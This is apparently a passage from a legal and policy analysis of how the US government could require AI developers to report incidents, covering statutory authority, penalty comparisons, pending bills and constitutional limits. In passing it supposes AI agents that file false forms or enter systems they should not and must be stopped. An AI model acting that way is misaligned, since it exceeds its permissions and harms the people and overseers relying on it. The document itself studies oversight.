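| Element | What the officials wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A "national security obligation", and a memorandum of understanding with frontier labs | A statute that lets them require reports |
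| Covered companies | "SI companies" | A threshold or definition |
| Trigger | "Incidents involving their models" | What counts as an incident, and how serious it must be |
| Recipient | Nobody named, though Anthropic had contacted the task force | An office with an address and a duty to respond |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | The event that starts the clock |
| Penalty | Failures "will not be tolerated" | An amount, and someone with the power to impose it |

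The wording is broad enough to cover a two-person start-up whose customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy, though the officials presumably did not want reports of such cases. American courts don't let the government punish people under rules this unclear. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the regulator had not given them fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could break its rules.

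Besides reports, the officials wanted companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement, and they told Anthropic to be fully open at once with the affected organisations and the public. Immediate publication could help attackers if a flaw had not yet been fixed, and companies would be less candid if they expected investigators to read every report.

A demand without legal force can still work if companies fear the government. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this one as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who helps lead the task force, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. After the Fable episode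 in June, companies have reason to take the threat seriously. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. If officials used them to punish a late report, the company could challenge the decision in court, and it could not have known beforehand what "cooperate" required.

### From the September accord to a reporting system

Until October, the administration had avoided imposing duties on AI companies. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order aimed to strengthen the country's cyber defences but did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework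 for reviewing unreleased models also lacked a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, even though the Hugging Face breach was such an incident.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, with four layers of controls and auditing and a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed but called it only "a start". On the same day, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The October statement refers to "SI companies" for this reason, but the new term gave officials no new power over them.

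Trump then named four officials to lead the task force, which has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). This lack of authority may be why the task force's October statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the labs. If that memorandum is the accord, it is a poor basis for a duty on all AI companies, because only six had signed it, and Amazon and Microsoft were not among them. Another document, a "Joint Commitment" between the White House and leading developers, is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation.

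The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". It also assigned Michael to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

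Michael is an awkward choice because his department was still fighting Anthropic in court over the supply chain label. A developer deciding how much to tell him about a failure would have to consider whether the Pentagon might use the information in a contract dispute.

In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the task force will be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force. A week later, the White House was urging agencies to be more lenient with companies that report. The two policies could be compatible if prosecutors pursued companies for concealment and regulators were lenient with those that reported, but no published rule sets this out.

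Wasinger and Yang (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, that the 120-day review will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds. Three days earlier, Fischer and Presta had still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

### Where the authority could come from

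A president cannot create a duty for private companies by calling it a matter of national security. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power to do so. A task force that wants to require reports therefore has to find a statute that authorizes the requirement.

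President Biden's administration based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the president require reports and records from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer or enforce the Act. The section also covers studies of "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense". The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

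Section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency before asking questions, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey ordinary industries. This weakens the argument, made by Americans for Prosperity Foundation and other critics, that the 2024 proposal was an overreach because the Act is an emergency law. A better objection is that the section supports studies of industry, whereas a permanent duty to report on model safety looks more like regulation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

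Opponents could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. A few thousand hours of paperwork for at most 15 companies is hardly a question of that scale. A survey asking which models defence suppliers use and how reliable they are would probably survive a challenge. A rule requiring every developer to report an agent that files false forms would be harder to justify, because it has so little connection to defence production.

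The task force could also use a power held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer specific questions about their business and practices in special reports. In January 2024, it used this power to question Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft about their investments and partnerships in AI. It could also order the main developers to list every control incident of the past year.

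Section 6(b) is better suited to studies than to urgent warnings. The commission must approve the orders, and the White House budget office must normally clear the questions if they go to ten or more companies. The statutory penalty for not answering is $100 a day before adjustment for inflation, and it starts only 30 days after the commission notifies the company of its default. Still, the commission could use these orders to collect a first set of comparable answers while Congress debates a permanent law.

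The choice of authority also determines how easily a successor can end the duty. Trump needed only to revoke Biden's order, because the quarterly reports had never become a final rule. If the Commerce Department had finished the rule, the new administration would normally have had to propose its repeal, consider comments and give reasons that a court could review, but it could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime. Section 705 is also temporary, since it expires two years after the Act does. Only a separate statute, with an enforcer who does not answer to the White House alone, would ensure that the reports continued under any president.

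### What a company would pay for silence

The existing laws differ enormously in what they can cost a company. The table uses an invented developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of the developer's revenue | Time it takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand | None stated | – | – |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for a wilful failure | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |
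| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million | 11 days |

Suppose the developer discovers an incident that would cost it $10 million in lost customers if it became known. Under California's law, hiding the incident would be cheaper even if the company were certain to pay the maximum fine, provided the customers never found out why. Under the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, hiding it would cost more on average than disclosing it if the chance of a fine exceeded about 1.7%. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate and may impose far less than the maximum, but even a tenth of the maximum would deter hiding the incident if the chance of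 a fine exceeded about 17%.

If this developer hid 20 incidents and a court counted each as a separate violation, California's maximum fine would be $20 million, still only 0.1% of the developer's revenue. For a company just above the state's $500 million revenue threshold, the $1 million maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of revenue. The fine therefore hurts the largest developers least, although their models are probably the most capable.

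California's penalty clause has a more basic gap, because it applies only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with no revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so Cal OES has to persuade that office to act when a company fails to report.

Even the EU's penalty does little to deter a company that is unlikely to be caught, so Illinois's yearly audits may strengthen enforcement more than a larger fine would.

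A single maximum fine also gives a company that has missed the deadline little reason to file a late report. A daily charge would fix this. A law could charge, for example, 0.01% of annual revenue for each day of delay, which is $2 million a day for this developer. A report ten days late would cost $20 million, and waiting another ten days would double that, so the company would still have a reason to file. The charge should start only once the reporting deadline has passed.

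The EU can restrict a model as well as fine its developer, and for a large developer the restriction could cost much more than a fine of 3% of turnover. US prosecutors can seek prison sentences under the Defense Production Act, but they must prove that a person acted wilfully, which is difficult when a dozen employees each knew part of what had happened.

### The bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give companies seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress. The bill would fix two of the faults in the White House demand by naming a recipient and setting a deadline in days.

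Commerce is a sensible recipient in some ways, because CAISI's testers could try to reproduce a reported failure and the department can restrict a model through export controls. But a company might be guarded in what it reports to a department that can cut off its foreign customers, so the law should specify when a report can lead to export restrictions.

The bill's seven-day deadline is less than half of California's 15 days but more than twice the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. The bill could keep the seven days for the full report and also require a short notice within 72 hours.

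If the company and the department each used all the time allowed, Congress would hear of an incident on the ninth day. That is soon enough to hold a hearing or change a law, and Congress does not need to respond to an emergency itself. Sending it full reports would be risky, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court accepted that a senator could not be prosecuted for reading the secret Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee meeting. A member who read out a report on how to bypass a model's safeguards in the same way could not be penalized for leaking it. The department should therefore send Congress a summary, and show the technical details to a few members or staff only when they need them.

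Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House as H.R. 9925, will both expire unless the current Congress passes them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but the Democrats who won the midterm elections will then control which bills reach a vote. A new law would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Any federal duty is therefore likely to come after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January.

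### Compelled statements

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts most readily accept duties to state plain facts about a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" terms to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Such a requirement must concern factual, uncontroversial information and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court kept this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) but struck down notices that California required pregnancy centres to give.

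Two decisions by the federal appeals court for California and other western states show how a reporting law could fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked part of a California law that made large social media companies report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this forced companies to reveal their opinions on contentious subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a requirement that online businesses write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce that risk. It did so even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

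A duty to report AI incidents is much easier to defend. Which system an agent entered, when it did so and whether the company has stopped it are matters of fact, and reporting them requires no opinion on a public controversy. The same is true of test results. A duty to explain why a model's risks are acceptable, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, is harder to defend. A developer could argue that it compels an opinion, much as the assessments in *NetChoice* did. California could reply that those assessments concerned lawful speech that children might see, whereas a report on whether a model helps people make biological weapons concerns a physical danger. That is a good reply, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

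A legislature can avoid most of this risk by writing the form carefully. It can require a company to run certain tests, which regulates conduct, and then to report the results. It can ask for any risk assessment the company has already made, instead of dictating a conclusion. It should avoid making companies apply the government's labels to themselves. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), which concerned minerals from a war zone, an appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not make companies describe their products as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". By the same reasoning, companies should report what the agent did, and officials should decide whether to call it "catastrophic".

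A court can strike down even a confidential reporting requirement if the government makes little use of the reports. California once required charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement, partly because the state had rarely used the lists to investigate anyone. The state had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The case concerned the freedom to join groups without exposure, so it does not directly protect an AI company's test results. But a state that collected AI reports for years without acting on them would give challengers a similar argument. The foundation that won the case also opposed the 2024 federal proposal.

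Companies sometimes also worry that a report will incriminate them. A corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, though its employees do. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, even though this could help prosecutors. In the main opinion, the justices stressed that the law was meant to settle civil claims and applied to drivers generally, not to a group suspected of crimes. A duty to report AI incidents resembles this law if it applies to every frontier developer and asks for basic facts, but asking the signing executive to describe their own negligence would go too far.

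### Searches of business records

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies limited protection against written questions. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected when the FTC ordered them to file reports on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court sided with the FTC, requiring only that an inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite and that the information be reasonably relevant. An agency may ask for information just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

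*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is an even closer precedent for a routine reporting duty. The Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, even when the bank is not suspected of anything. A quarterly form on AI models would probably pass the same test if its questions were specific. The White House demand for "incidents involving their models" might be too indefinite to pass, even if a statute authorized it.

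Inspections need more care than reports. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police examine hotel guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court held that hotel owners must have a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before complying. It recognises an exception for a few closely regulated trades, such as liquor and firearms, but AI development has no comparable history of close regulation. A law that gives officials access to agents' records should therefore let the company object to a judge, who would rule within days, and require the company to preserve the records until then.

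Demanding users' private data could also expose a reporting law to legal challenge. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and another rental platform hand over monthly data on nearly all their hosts in the city. The judge thought that demanding so much private business information, without suspicion of any particular host, was probably an unreasonable search. An AI law that required developers to hand over every agent transcript each quarter would invite the same challenge. A law that required quarterly counts, and transcripts only after a serious incident, would be much easier to defend.

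### Whether federal law can override the states

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress could therefore end the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois by forbidding states to impose them on developers. A proposed ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill would have restricted state AI laws more widely, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

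The president cannot do the same by himself. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. But in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can override state law only when acting within powers Congress has given it. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and that authority would be hard to extend to testing a model that has not yet left the company's servers.

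The October demand does not displace the state laws either. It called on companies to cooperate with state as well as federal law enforcement, which makes sense only if the states still have a role.

Without a clear statement from Congress, a court would ask whether a company could obey both governments and whether the state law got in the way of a federal purpose. Different deadlines would not normally create a conflict, because if Moran's bill allowed seven days and New York allowed 72 hours, a developer could satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. A conflict would be more plausible if federal officials ordered a company to keep a flaw secret while a state required a detailed report on it. A federal law could prevent this by letting the company send the state a basic notice at once and withhold the sensitive details until federal officials released them.

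Developers might also argue that California is regulating companies and computers in other states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on how farmers must house the pigs whose meat is sold in the state. Most of those farmers were elsewhere, but the law treated them the same as Californian ones. SB 53 likewise does not favour local developers. A state would find it harder to defend requiring reports on a model that nobody trained, sold or used there.

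Congress has good reason to want one national form, since developers would otherwise have to describe the same incident to several offices. It could set a federal minimum and let states ask for more, or it could replace the state duties. Replacing them is defensible only if the federal duty covers at least as much and already works. If Congress had cancelled state reporting in 2022, when it passed the cyber-reporting law whose rule is still unfinished, officials would have gone more than four years without either state or federal reports. An AI statute should therefore keep each state duty in force until the federal office has opened its portal, published its form and begun accepting reports.
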